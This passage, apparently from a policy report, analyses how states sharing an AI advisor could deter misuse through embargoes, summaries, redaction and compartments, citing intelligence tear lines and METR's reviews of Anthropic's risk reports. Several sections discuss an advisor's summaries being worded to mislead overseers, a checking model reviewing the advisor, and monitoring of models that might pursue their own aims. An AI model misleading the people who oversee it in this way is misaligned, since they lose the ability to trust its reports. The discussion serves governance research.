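The closest natural experiment on delay and misconduct comes from executive pay. A share option lets an executive buy shares later at a price set on the day of the grant. A company can make the option worth more by falsely dating the grant to an earlier day, when the shares were cheaper. This practice, called backdating, becomes easier the longer the company can wait before reporting the grant.

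Until August 2002, US executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report stock option grants. From 29 August 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, required a report within two business days and published it a day later. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, used the change to estimate from share prices how much backdating had occurred. If companies choose grant dates with hindsight, the shares will seem to fall just before a grant and rise just after it, by more than movements in the wider market can explain.

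For large companies, the unexplained rise on the day after a grant fell by almost 80%, from 1.26% before the new rule to 0.27% after it. The unexplained rise over the 30 trading days after a grant fell from 3.67% to 0.99%. Heron and Lie then grouped 3,735 grants made after the change by how long the executive took to report them. The table shows the changes that market movements do not explain.

| Time from grant to report | Change in the 30 trading days up to the grant | Change in the 30 trading days after the grant |
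|---|---|---|
| Within one day | −0.35% | 0.27% |
| Two days | −1.18% | 1.85% |
| Three days | −1.81% | 2.57% |
| More than three days | −3.14% | 7.31% |

Neither figure for the quickest reports is statistically different from zero. The pattern appears at two days and is strongest when executives reported late. About a fifth of the grants were reported later than the two-day rule allowed, and Heron and Lie concluded that the regulator should shorten the deadline to one day at most and enforce it.

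The two halves of this evidence partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The new rule arrived soon after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when investors were already watching executives more closely, so the rule may not have caused all of the fall. But that scrutiny cannot explain why, in the same period, late reports showed a strong pattern and prompt ones showed none. Executives also chose when to report, and those who meant to backdate had a reason to report late, so the table reflects both what delay makes possible and who chooses to delay. With a shared advisor the second effect would disappear, because the advisor, not A, would release the answer.

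Backdating also differs from the offence that worries B. Executives used the delay to rewrite the record, which an advisor could prevent by proving that nobody had altered a sealed answer or its date. A would use the delay to exploit an accurately recorded answer. In both cases, though, gains grow with the length of the delay, and even a short delay can be worth abusing.

Smaller companies showed a stronger pattern than large ones under the same two-day rule, with an unexplained share-price rise of 0.82% on the day after a grant. Heron and Lie suggest this is because small companies' share prices swing more, which makes backdating more profitable, and because investors watch these companies less. If the second explanation is right, an embargo deters only when somebody will read the answer after it is released. B would have to notice the answer about radars among the thousands that a shared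 advisor might release that day.

### How long an embargo can be

The model of deterrence from the start of the report gives a rough limit. Let d be the length of the embargo in months. A's exclusive use ends on publication, so T equals d, up to the 12 months for which the advantage lasts. The other members recognise the misuse only when they read the answer, so t also equals d. Suppose that q is 0.8, meaning they have four chances in five of understanding what A did. With a gain of 10 a month and a penalty of 100, A is deterred as long as

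10 × d < 80 / 1.02^d

The right-hand side is almost exactly 80 × e^(−0.02d), and the two sides are equal at about 7 months. If AI helps A exploit the answer faster, so that g is 30, the limit falls to about 2.5 months. Discounting makes little difference, since without it the limits would be 8 and 2.7 months. The limit depends mainly on the size of the expected penalty relative to the monthly gain. If the others had only a 40% chance of recognising the misuse, the first limit would fall to 3.7 months.

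The same calculation shows how embargoes from other fields would perform.

| Length of embargo | Where it comes from | Expected penalty | A's gain at 10 a month | A's gain at 30 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Project Zero's planned deadline from 2028 | 78 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 months | Project Zero's deadline in 2026 | 75 | 30 | 90 |
| 18 months | US patent applications | 56 | 120 | 360 |
| 25 years | US secret records | 0.2 | 120 | 360 |

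Only the one-month embargo deters A at both rates of gain. The patent and declassification periods do not deter A at either rate, but neither exists to stop anyone from exploiting a secret. Patent law is meant to encourage inventors to share what they know, and releasing old government records mostly helps historians and citizens judge the past.

Events in 2026 suggest that the higher rate is more realistic, at least where A can do its damage with software. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reported that AI had turned a patch into a working attack in half an hour, a job that used to take experienced specialists days. Silvanovich now treats the time between a patch's release and an attack as roughly zero. Project Zero therefore plans to cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

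Faster exploitation also violates the model's assumption that A gains the same amount each month. Suppose A can collect 90 of its possible 120 in the first month. Even a one-month embargo would then fail, because the expected penalty is only 78. For answers that A can use at once, the length of the embargo hardly matters unless it is close to zero.

AI also makes some legitimate secrets harder to keep for long, so a shorter embargo gives up less protection than it used to. Anthropic cut its own deadlines because different people were increasingly finding the same flaws, and a secret that others are about to discover is not worth protecting for long. In 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw with the groups that distribute the operating system. According to The Decoder, others who had found the flaw independently broke the embargo within hours.

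Some repairs will speed up less than others. Anthropic accepts that some flaws in critical infrastructure cannot be fixed in 30 or 45 days and will agree to longer periods for them. If A needs a year to replace equipment in its grid, a one- or two-month embargo would end long before the work was finished and the weak points would be published, but a year-long embargo would not deter a member from asking the radar question. No single delay suits both cases, so a short default with extensions for repairs would work better, as long as someone other than A checks that the repairs are real. Members should also agree in advance when the default will be shortened, as Project Zero has done, because a period set in a treaty may be far too long a year later.

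### A lead too large to punish

All these calculations assume that the other members can still punish A when the embargo ends. The most serious objection to delayed publication is that they may be unable to. One answer might give A what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world. By the end of the embargo, A could ignore the others' protests, seize the advisor or block the answer's release. The penalty would then be zero, and even a very short embargo would not deter A.

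A small chance of such a lead may be enough to undo deterrence. Suppose the radar answer has some chance of putting A beyond punishment, and A values this outcome at 1,000, or a hundred months of ordinary gain. Under a three-month embargo at the lower rate of gain, A would ask the question if that chance were above about 4%. If A valued the outcome at 10,000, a 0.5% chance would be enough. Cutting the embargo to one month raises the 4% threshold only to about 6%, though the shorter time may also make the decisive lead less likely.

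One reply is that A would still need time to turn an answer into a capability. To blind B's radars, A would have to build, test and install equipment, which would give the others a chance to notice. *Against racing to AGI* similarly questions whether even a lead in AI itself would be decisive. The reply is reasonable for most physical weapons, which need factories and trained people. It is weaker for attacks on computer systems, where the advisor's answer might be the finished weapon. It is also weaker if A has enough AI of its own to shorten the building work. Forethought's estimate that an advanced AI could do a month's thinking in a day is some evidence that AI could shorten it.

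Another reply is that A's lead may not last as long as the embargo. Every member can question the same advisor, so B could get the radar answer by asking about weaknesses in its own radars. Careful members would ask such questions regularly. The trend towards independent discovery in software supports this. But B still has to think of the right question before A acts on the answer, and a decisive idea may be one that nobody else was looking for.

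Members could also publish answers on the most dangerous subjects immediately, but that would spread the method of attack before B had repaired its radars. If an answer is dangerous no matter who has it, publishing it immediately may be worse than letting only A have it.

A better response is to make A wait as well. For a short list of subjects, the advisor would announce that A had asked about radars but give the answer to nobody, including A, until the other members had had a set time to object. A would have no exclusive use of the answer during that time, and the dangerous details would not spread. The wait would hurt honest members who need an answer quickly, such as one whose own radars have just stopped working, which is a strong reason to keep the list short. The objection to the ordinary embargo still holds for the subjects on the list, so delayed publication suits only answers whose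 misuse the other members could survive and punish.

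## Publishing summaries and withholding the full answers

The other members can read a summary on the day A asks, whereas an embargo hides the whole answer for a set time. B would therefore learn of the radar question months earlier than under an embargo, although it could not use the summary to repair anything. Summaries work only if readers can recognise a hostile question from them.

### What a summary can contain

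The advisor could publish a count of questions, a subject label for each one, a paragraph giving the gist, or the answer with its sensitive passages removed. The table shows invented summaries of A's three questions at each level of detail.

| Level | Battery formula | A's own grid | B's radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | One question on energy this week | One question on infrastructure this week | One question on defence this week |
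| Subject label | Battery chemistry | Weak points in electricity networks | Weak points in radar networks |
| Gist | A asked which of two coatings stops a sulphur battery from losing capacity. The cheaper one works. | A asked which failures in its grid would cause the widest blackout. The answer lists nine sites in the north. | A asked how to blind the type of radar B uses without alerting the operators. The answer gives one method. |
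| Redacted answer | The reasoning and predicted performance, without the recipe | Advice on repairs, without the sites | Why the method works, without the equipment needed |

The label on the radar question, "Weak points in radar networks", does little to help B because it would fit just as well if A owned the radars and wanted to protect them. Suppose the members ask 20 questions a year under this label, and one is hostile. A reader who sees only the label has one chance in 20 of picking it out. If 15 of the innocent questions are about the asker's own radars, adding the radars' owner to the summary improves the odds to one in five. If only one of the four remaining innocent questions is about how to avoid notice, adding that the asker wants to avoid notice improves the odds to one in two. These two facts help B more than a page about radar technology would.

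A fuller gist of the battery answer would reveal too much. A's competitors would learn from two sentences about coatings which chemistry A has chosen, that the problem has a solution and that the solution is cheap. A competent laboratory could then test the likely coatings and find the right one. Anthropic and OpenAI had to judge the same kind of risk in December 2026, when they warned of weaknesses in widely used encryption without naming the algorithms. Redacted answers are even riskier, because a member with its own capable AI can often work out a missing step from the steps before and after it.

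No single level suits all three questions, so a short form would work better than free text. It could record who asked, the general field, whose property or people the question concerns, whether the asker wanted to avoid notice, and whether the answer contains a working method. The entry for the battery would be "A, energy storage, own product, no concealment, working method", which reveals little. The entry for the radars would alarm B immediately. However, the form fails if A owns the same model of radar and asks only about its own, because B could then read even the whole question and not recognise the attack.

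*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptions of an AI training dataset from access to it. The most limited form of access is a yes-or-no reply about whether the dataset includes a given document. A shared advisor could also give B this kind of reply when B asks whether anyone has received an answer about the type of radar B uses. Members would have to restrict such queries to their own property, or C could use them to find out which battery chemistry A was studying.

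### How often the others must recognise misuse

The deterrence model gives a target for summaries. The full answer stays closed, so A keeps its exclusive use for all 12 months unless the others recognise the misuse. Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest probability of recognition, q, that deters A:

q > g × T / [g × (T − t) + L / (1 + r)^t]

| When the others recognise the misuse | Lowest q if A gains 10 a month | Lowest q if A gains 30 a month |
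|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 55% | 78% |
| After 1 month | 58% | 84% |
| After 3 months | 65% | 99% |

At the lower rate of gain, speed matters little. A summary that arrives after a month deters A if it gives the others a 70% chance of recognising the misuse, while an instant label that gives them a 40% chance does not. At the higher rate the members need both speed and clarity, and after three months even a near-perfect summary is barely enough to deter A. With odds of one in 20 or one in five, the others could hardly punish A on the summary alone. They would have to treat it as a reason to investigate, and their chance of recognising the misuse would depend on what they could then find out.

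### Who writes the summary

The asking member knows best which details are sensitive, but it also has the strongest motive to mislead, and it can do so without lying. For example, A could defend every word of a summary that described the radar question as "a study of the resilience of sensor networks".

A secretariat, meaning a permanent staff employed by all the members, has less reason to protect A. But its staff would have to read everyone's secrets, understand chemistry as well as radar, and keep up with thousands of answers a day. They would also learn that they are blamed for leaks but not for vague summaries, so their summaries would probably grow vaguer over the years.

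The advisor could summarise every answer in seconds and apply the same standard to each, but its summaries could still mislead the other members. A might word its question so that the summary sounds dull, for instance by presenting the question as part of a safety review. Whoever controls the advisor's instructions could tell it to be brief about certain subjects. If the advisor misunderstood a question's purpose when answering, its summary would probably misdescribe the question too.

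A second AI model could check the advisor's work by estimating the probability that a neutral reader of the full answer would say it helps someone attack another member. This format is borrowed from the Scientist AI design, which returns the probability that a statement is true. It would be harder for the advisor to influence this number than to soften its own wording, though it could still try. AI companies already use their models in a related way. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of the company's misalignment assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Claude is reviewing its own developer's case about models like itself, so members who share an advisor should prefer a checking model from a different developer.

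The advisor should probably fill in the form, the asker should be able to suggest corrections but not veto the summary, and the secretariat should compare summaries with the originals. Random checks are more likely to catch repeated cheating than a single offence. If the staff check one summary in 20, they have a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20 misleading summaries, but only a 5% chance of catching the one that matters to B. They should therefore check every summary about weapons, other members' infrastructure or concealment, and sample the rest.

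### Tear lines in American intelligence

US intelligence agencies have long written summaries of this kind, called tear lines. The name comes from a line across a printed report. Agencies could safely tear off the text below it and pass it to people who weren't allowed to see the rest. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012) linked the current rules to the 2004 law that reorganised American intelligence.

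The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set those rules in September 2012 in Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. The directive defines a tear line as the part of a report that gives its substance "without identifying sensitive sources, methods, or other operational information". Its facts and judgements must be consistent with the original report. Agencies generally have to attach a tear line to any report about a threat, and readers can request one if it is missing. The agency must normally reply to a routine request within seven days and to an urgent one within 24 hours. If it refuses, it must give a reason. The requester can then appeal to the head of that agency and, if they cannot agree, to the Director of National Intelligence.

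Two of the details would improve a shared advisor's summaries. When an unevaluated report identifies a specific American target or a method of attack, the agency must attach an unclassified tear line that police and other local authorities can read. This rule gives priority to the target's identity, which B most needs to know and a subject label omits. The agency must also rate the source's credibility in the tear line, as "undetermined" if it has too little information or "potentially credible" if it has grounds for belief. An advisor could mark its confidence in the same way when it describes a question as hostile.

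The comparison is weaker on motive. An agency that writes a tear line generally wants the reader to understand it, because the agency is warning its own side about somebody else, whereas A would be writing about its own conduct. Under Directive 209, the agency that produced the report must approve the wording, and a shared advisor that copied this rule would let A edit the warning about itself. The agencies also have a common superior who can settle an appeal, which five sovereign states lack. Agencies may leave out eight categories of material, including covert action and anything a foreign government supplied on restrictive terms. Members would surely ask for similar exceptions, and A's radar question would easily fit under "covert action".

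The directive is evidence that experienced officials think such summaries are workable. It does not show how often agencies meet the deadlines or how often readers act on what they receive.

### The European template for training data

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, so that authors and others can protect their rights. Developers regard much of this information as a trade secret. The template that the European Commission published in July 2025 tries to satisfy both sides by asking for more detail about some sources than others. Developers name the large public datasets they used. For text and images collected from the internet, they list the domains that supplied the most material, generally the top 10%. For commercially licensed data, they say little more than whether they have licences and what types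 of content these cover.

A shared advisor could use this structure. The members would decide once, in a treaty or its annex, how much to disclose for each category of question, so they wouldn't argue over individual answers. The form for the battery could be as brief as the European entry for licensed data, and the form for weapons could be as specific as the entry for internet domains.

Shen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that such forms achieve their aims. They describe a "specification gap" between the purpose of a disclosure and the information that purpose requires. People told only that a dataset contains personal information cannot check whether it includes theirs. Similarly, B cannot tell from a subject label whether its own radars are at risk. There is also an "enforcement gap", because outsiders find it very hard to check a description of training data by examining the finished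 model. A model can memorise a text without reproducing it, and questioning the model cannot reveal whether the people who labelled the data received the stated pay. A false description may come to light only if someone who knows the truth complains.

The specification gap is a serious problem for an advisor, but the members can close it by deciding what B must be able to learn before they design the form. Enforcement should be easier than with training data, because the exact question and answer exist as text and anyone allowed to read the original can compare it with the summary in a few minutes.

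### What disappears with the details

Carnegie and Carson consider why states don't simply remove the sensitive parts of their evidence and publish the conclusion, a practice intelligence officers call scrubbing. They give two objections, and the practical one is that the sensitive details are often the useful ones. A total figure for economic harm may not settle a trade dispute, because the ruling can depend on a single company's balance sheet or a contract with a supplier. Peacekeepers who hear only that someone has broken a ceasefire cannot confirm the claim or look for further evidence.

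The political objection is that a bare assertion by an interested state is hard to believe. Carnegie and Carson cite the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's observation that a reader with no information about the source may reasonably suspect manipulation. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* directs American intelligence agencies to include information about sources in their analysis "to enhance the credibility and transparency" of the work, but a tear line leaves out information about sensitive sources.

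Reviews of Anthropic's safety reports in 2026 allow a test of both objections, because outsiders from METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and described how it differed from the public one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that the company had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

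This supports the practical objection. The withheld examples changed an expert reader's assessment, and someone who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring. The public learned of the difference because METR was able to publish its view. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

Two weeks later METR published a larger study with far more redactions, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Some of the redactions were difficult even to describe clearly, because a description might reveal what they covered.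 Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that METR regretted leaving readers to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. The political objection therefore applies even when an independent body has read everything, since readers who do not trust METR have little else to go on.

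One summary from the same episode was accurate but still misleading. Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two, called it more likely too high than too low, and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When a summary reports only which side of a line a figure falls on, readers cannot distinguish 1.97 from 1.2. Forms for a shared advisor should ask for a range wherever the answer is a matter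 of degree.

METR's handling of redactions suggests a partial remedy. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended significantly on that material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also covered both the company's argument and the redactions in the public version. A secretariat could add a similar line to each of the advisor's summaries, stating whether the missing text would change a reader's view. The line would reveal almost nothing secret, and it would make a phrase such as "resilience of sensor networks"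 much harder for A to use.

How far the members could rely on that line depends on what they ask the secretariat to judge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgement, and points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. An official who reads the radar answer has an easier task, because whether a text explains how to disable another member's equipment is mostly a question of fact, and two honest readers would usually agree. Detection also requires less information than a trade ruling does, because B needs to know that A asked about its radars but doesn't need to know the method. B will need more than a summary if it wants C, D and E to join in a penalty, so a right to demand the full answer in a dispute would make summaries more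 effective.

### What readers infer from a gap

Companies listed in the United States provide evidence on how outsiders react to redactions. They must publicly file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but they may black out terms that would help competitors. In *Redacted Disclosure* (2006), the accounting researchers Robert Verrecchia and Joseph Weber found that the decision to redact was related to the competition a company faced, as one would expect if companies were protecting real secrets. Redaction was also associated with signs that investors feared trading against someone better informed, such as a wider gap between the buying and selling prices of the shares. In *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (2016), Audra Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson reported that nearly 40% of companies selling shares to the public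 for the first time redacted something, and that these companies sold their shares at a larger discount to the price the market then set.

Investors apparently demand compensation for information they cannot see, even when a company has a legitimate reason to hide it. These studies compare companies that chose to redact with companies that did not, so some of the difference may come from the kind of business. A young drug company, for example, has more secrets than a supermarket and is also harder to value.

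Members of a shared advisor can respond to redactions with suspicion, though not by lowering a share price. How suspicious they should be depends on how often innocent askers redact. Suppose the advisor gives 200 answers, 10 of them hostile, and A redacts the details of every hostile one. If innocent askers redact half of the other 190, 10 of the 105 redacted answers are hostile, or about 10%. If they redact only one in ten, the share is 10 of 29, or 34%. A stricter limit on redaction therefore makes hostile questions easier to spot, but it also casts more suspicion on each honest member that keeps a battery formula to itself.

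Under American rules, companies needed the regulator's permission to redact contracts until 2019. Since then they have been able to redact many contracts without asking first, and the regulator can demand the full text later. For a shared advisor, prior approval is safer for answers about weapons and other members' property, where a single hidden answer could do great harm. Later checks would be enough for commercial research.

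### Piecing summaries together

Summaries that are harmless individually may reveal a secret when read together. If the advisor publishes an entry whenever A asks about its battery, competitors might read in March that A is comparing coatings for sulphur electrodes, in April that it wants the price of a titanium compound, and in May that it is looking for factories that can handle a certain solvent. None of these entries contains the formula, but a chemist could guess most of it from all three. AI makes this kind of inference easy, and everyone who shares the advisor has access to a very capable AI.

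Even anonymous counts reveal a good deal in a group of five. Suppose the advisor reports that members asked seven questions about radar this month. If B, C, D and E compare notes and find that they asked six between them, they know that A asked the seventh. Publishing more totals makes the problem much worse. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that someone who obtains enough totals from a database of yes-or-no entries can reconstruct almost all of it, unless the totals contain substantial errors. Adding errors would protect the members' secrets, but with so few questions and members it would also make the counts nearly useless for detection.

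Redacted texts have a similar weakness if different people prepare several versions. Suppose each editor removes a dangerous passage 95% of the time. The chance that all ten independent versions omit it is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so a reader who checks all ten has about a 40% chance of finding the passage. The advisor should therefore produce one version of each summary and give it to everybody. Before releasing a summary, the advisor should also work out what a reader could infer by combining it with all the earlier ones.

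The same inference can help B detect a hostile plan that another member has split into dull questions. A might ask separately how radio waves scatter, when a type of radar is maintained and how its operators are trained. If a public log lists the three labels under A's name, B has a chance to recognise the plan. B loses that chance if the advisor removes the names or merges the entries into yearly totals. Members could keep A's name and the dates on entries about defence and other members' property, and publish only occasional totals for commercial research. A would then have reason to disguise its radar study as commercial work, so the advisor would need to assign the category based on the answer's content.

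## Sharing answers within selected groups of members

A compartment gives a few members the whole answer instead of giving every member a summary. These members can judge a question from its full text, and most of A's competitors never see the battery formula. But members outside the group may learn nothing, so it matters a great deal who is in the group and who chose them.

### How alliances decide who reads a document

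Intelligence alliances have used compartments for decades. A foreign official who wants to read a secret document usually has to pass several checks:

1. The document has a classification level, which reflects how much harm its disclosure would do. NATO has four levels, from NATO Restricted up to Cosmic Top Secret, and readers need a security clearance for all but the lowest.
2. The reader must need the document for a particular job. According to the US Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing II*, neither rank nor a high clearance is enough to open NATO's secrets, and readers also need a briefing on the specific level and type of information.
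3. The originator, meaning the government or agency that the information came from, lists the countries that may receive it.
4. Under originator control, anyone who wants to pass the document to people outside the original list must ask the originator first.

The American rules for the last two steps appear in a manual that ODNI (2021) released after a freedom of information request. A document labelled "REL TO USA, FVEY" can be shared only within the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Another code, ACGU, covers the same group without New Zealand, so even this very close alliance has compartments. Officials mark each paragraph separately, and the whole document can go only to countries on every paragraph's list. If one paragraph is open to Japan and New Zealand and another only to New Zealand, Japan cannot have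 the whole document.

If a shared advisor copied this overlap rule, A could easily keep answers from other members. Suppose the radar answer would normally go to B, C and D. If A included in its question a detail that D had supplied for A alone, only A and D would receive the answer. The advisor should instead split a mixed answer and send each member the parts it may see.

Under originator control, members must decide who originates an answer that a machine wrote. The UK government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020) treats only the government or international organisation that owns the information as its originator, even if a contractor produced it. By that reasoning, the advisor is like the contractor, and the joint organisation that owns it originates the answer. A still originates the secrets in its question, such as the map of its grid, so members could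 let A control those secrets and the joint organisation control the answer. If A controlled both, it could forbid C and D to warn B.

Another marking in the American manual lets a designated official decide on further sharing without consulting the originator. The advisor's secretariat could have the same power, and could then warn a member in danger without asking permission from the member that caused the danger.

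### Lighter rules among firms

Cyber-security teams use a simpler system called the Traffic Light Protocol, which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains. The sender gives each message a colour. Red limits it to the individual recipients, amber to their organisations and clients who need to know, and green to the wider security community. Anyone may see a message marked clear. A stricter form of amber excludes the clients. Recipients must ask the sender before sharing a message more widely. The labels have no legal force of their own, so the main penalty for ignoring one is that other teams stop sending warnings.

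The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, limits both what is shared and who receives it. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement that all the Forum's members had signed by March 2025. It covers flaws in AI models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Sharing is voluntary, and only member firms receive the information.

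A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that firms had exchanged security vulnerabilities, improved safety methods and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It credited legal and technical arrangements that protect intellectual property and keep the firms within competition law. However, the Forum was describing its own scheme and gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how much the firms held back. The Forum also planned to try sharing with AI companies outside the group, which suggests it sees six firms as too few.

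A coloured label takes a second to apply and needs no negotiation, so it suits urgent warnings among many teams. The Forum's agreement took the firms' experts and lawyers about a year, but it settles in advance which subjects the firms may discuss and gives them legal protection that a label cannot. Members of a shared advisor could use both methods, with a treaty to define the compartments and a label on each answer to show how widely a member could share it within its own government or firm.

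The sender in both schemes, as with tear lines, wants others to know of a danger, but a member with a hostile question does not. If sharing with the compartment were voluntary, A would share its grid question and keep the radar question to itself, so the advisor would have to send answers to the compartment automatically.

### Why a chosen audience can help

A member that would not describe its grid to everyone might do so if the answer were shared only with D, especially if the two grids are connected and a failure in one can black out both. D's engineers could also check the advice. Similarly, states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency more intelligence once it could protect what they supplied. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage AI developers to share information, including through voluntary briefings to governments.

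The other advantage is that insiders can object on the first day. They see the method as well as the subject, so a phrase such as "resilience of sensor networks" won't mislead them. This helps deter A only if insiders who recognise misuse also report it. Insiders can also verify a finding without publishing it, as Britain's cybersecurity agency did after the United States briefed it on the encryption weaknesses of December 2026.

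### Sorting answers by the harm a leak would do

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way to match information to audiences of different sizes. The paper is about what the British and American AI safety institutes (both since renamed), which are government bodies that test advanced models, should tell an international network of similar institutes.

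Thurnherr asks whether the information might include sensitive commercial material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it with the whole network. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually.

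| Tier | Examples | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Testing standards, definitions of an AI incident | The whole network |
| "Gray area" | Early safety research, detailed testing methods, test results for models already in use | Depends on the case |
| "High trust" | Test results for unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model weights | Possibly a trusted ally |

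Test results for an unreleased model move from the highest tier to the middle one when the company releases the model. A shared advisor could widen its compartments over time in the same way. For example, only D could read the grid answer until A had repaired the weak points, and then the other members could read it too.

Thurnherr's main argument for caution is that AI companies may stop cooperating with an institute that shares their secrets too widely. Thurnherr also points out that safety research and capability research are hard to separate, because a method for revealing a model's dangerous abilities can help someone misuse them, and the radar answer is likewise both useful and dangerous.

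However, the two tests would protect a hostile asker as well as an honest one. The battery formula is commercially sensitive, and a leak of either the grid answer or the radar answer would damage national security. All three would go in the highest tier, and A could keep the radar answer to itself or show it only to an ally. This problem did not arise under the framework, because the institutes were sharing facts about AI models, not plans against one another. A shared advisor needs a third test, based on whose people or property the answer could harm. Any member at risk should be told about the question, whatever the answer's tier.

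### Why sharing agreements hold or fail

In *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010), the political scientist James Igoe Walsh explains why agreements to share secrets are fragile. The sender can withhold or distort what it knows, and the receiver can pass the secrets to a third country or use them in ways the sender would never have accepted. Both kinds of cheating are hard to spot because everyone involved works in secret.

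Partners that trust each other and want similar things can accept this risk. Walsh argues that sharing can also work between partners with little trust if one of them dominates. The stronger state bears more of the cost, sets the rules and supervises its partner's work directly, and the weaker state accepts the intrusion because it needs the help. Walsh's earlier article, *Intelligence-Sharing in the European Union* (2006), concluded that common institutions were not enough to overcome mistrust between governments.

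An advisor solves part of this problem by sending its answer directly to the insiders, so that A cannot distort it. But the advisor cannot stop a receiver from misusing the answer. Supervision by a dominant member might prevent misuse, but it would also give that member power over the others.

The United States used such power on 5 March 2025, when it restricted intelligence sharing with Ukraine during the war with Russia. Dawn's *US cuts off intelligence-sharing with Ukraine* (2025) described the cut as a way to force an ally to the negotiating table. Just Security's *What Just Happened* warned that even small or temporary cuts can seriously weaken a country's defence in wartime. On 11 March, American and Ukrainian negotiators provisionally agreed on a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed its help. The Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*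 (2025) reported official confirmation the next day. The United States had also paused military aid, so the effect of the intelligence cut alone is uncertain.

In November, two unnamed sources said that Washington had threatened to cut off intelligence and weapons again unless Ukraine accepted the framework of a 28-point peace plan, according to the Cyprus Mail's *US threatens to cut intel, weapons to press Ukraine into peace deal* (2025). The Vibes' *U.S. accused of leveraging arms and intelligence* (2025) reported that an American official denied this. Ukraine still had to take the possibility seriously because Washington had cut off both in March.

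Some of America's partners withheld intelligence too. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said they were sharing less with the United States and working more closely with European services, according to DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025). Bertrand's *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (2025) reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on the boats were illegal and did not want to be complicit.

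The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the report that the UK had cut intelligence sharing over boat strikes a "false story", according to Reuters' *Rubio denies reporting that UK cut of intel sharing over boat strikes*. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (2025) treated the suspension as real and argued that international law required states to stop such support. Canada chose a narrower limit. It continued to work with the US Coast Guard but did not want its intelligence to help select boats for deadly strikes, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). Colombia's president ordered a complete halt to intelligence sharing, but the government reversed it within days, according to Aranguren Hernández's *Colombia backtracks on intelligence sharing suspension with US* (2025).

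Congress had trouble finding out what was happening. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, wrote to the director of national intelligence to ask whether the reports about Britain, Colombia and the Netherlands were true. A year later, Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported that the flow of intelligence to Congress and between federal agencies had slowed and at times stopped. According to Deutsch, the head of Dutch military intelligence said in 2026 that ties with Washington remained strong but that Europe should depend less on the United States. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) also described allies moving towards greater autonomy.

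If the report about Britain is accurate, it is evidence that an insider will sometimes object even when its closest ally misuses intelligence. But Britain could act because it controlled the intelligence. C cannot punish A by withholding answers that come from a jointly owned machine, so C would need a formal right to object and to warn B.

The Ukrainian case is a reason to guarantee each member's place in a compartment by treaty. If A could remove C from the group at will, it could make C's future access conditional on staying silent about the radar question. A member that leaks should lose its place only if the other members vote to remove it, and it should still receive warnings about threats to itself.

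### How leaks grow with the number of readers

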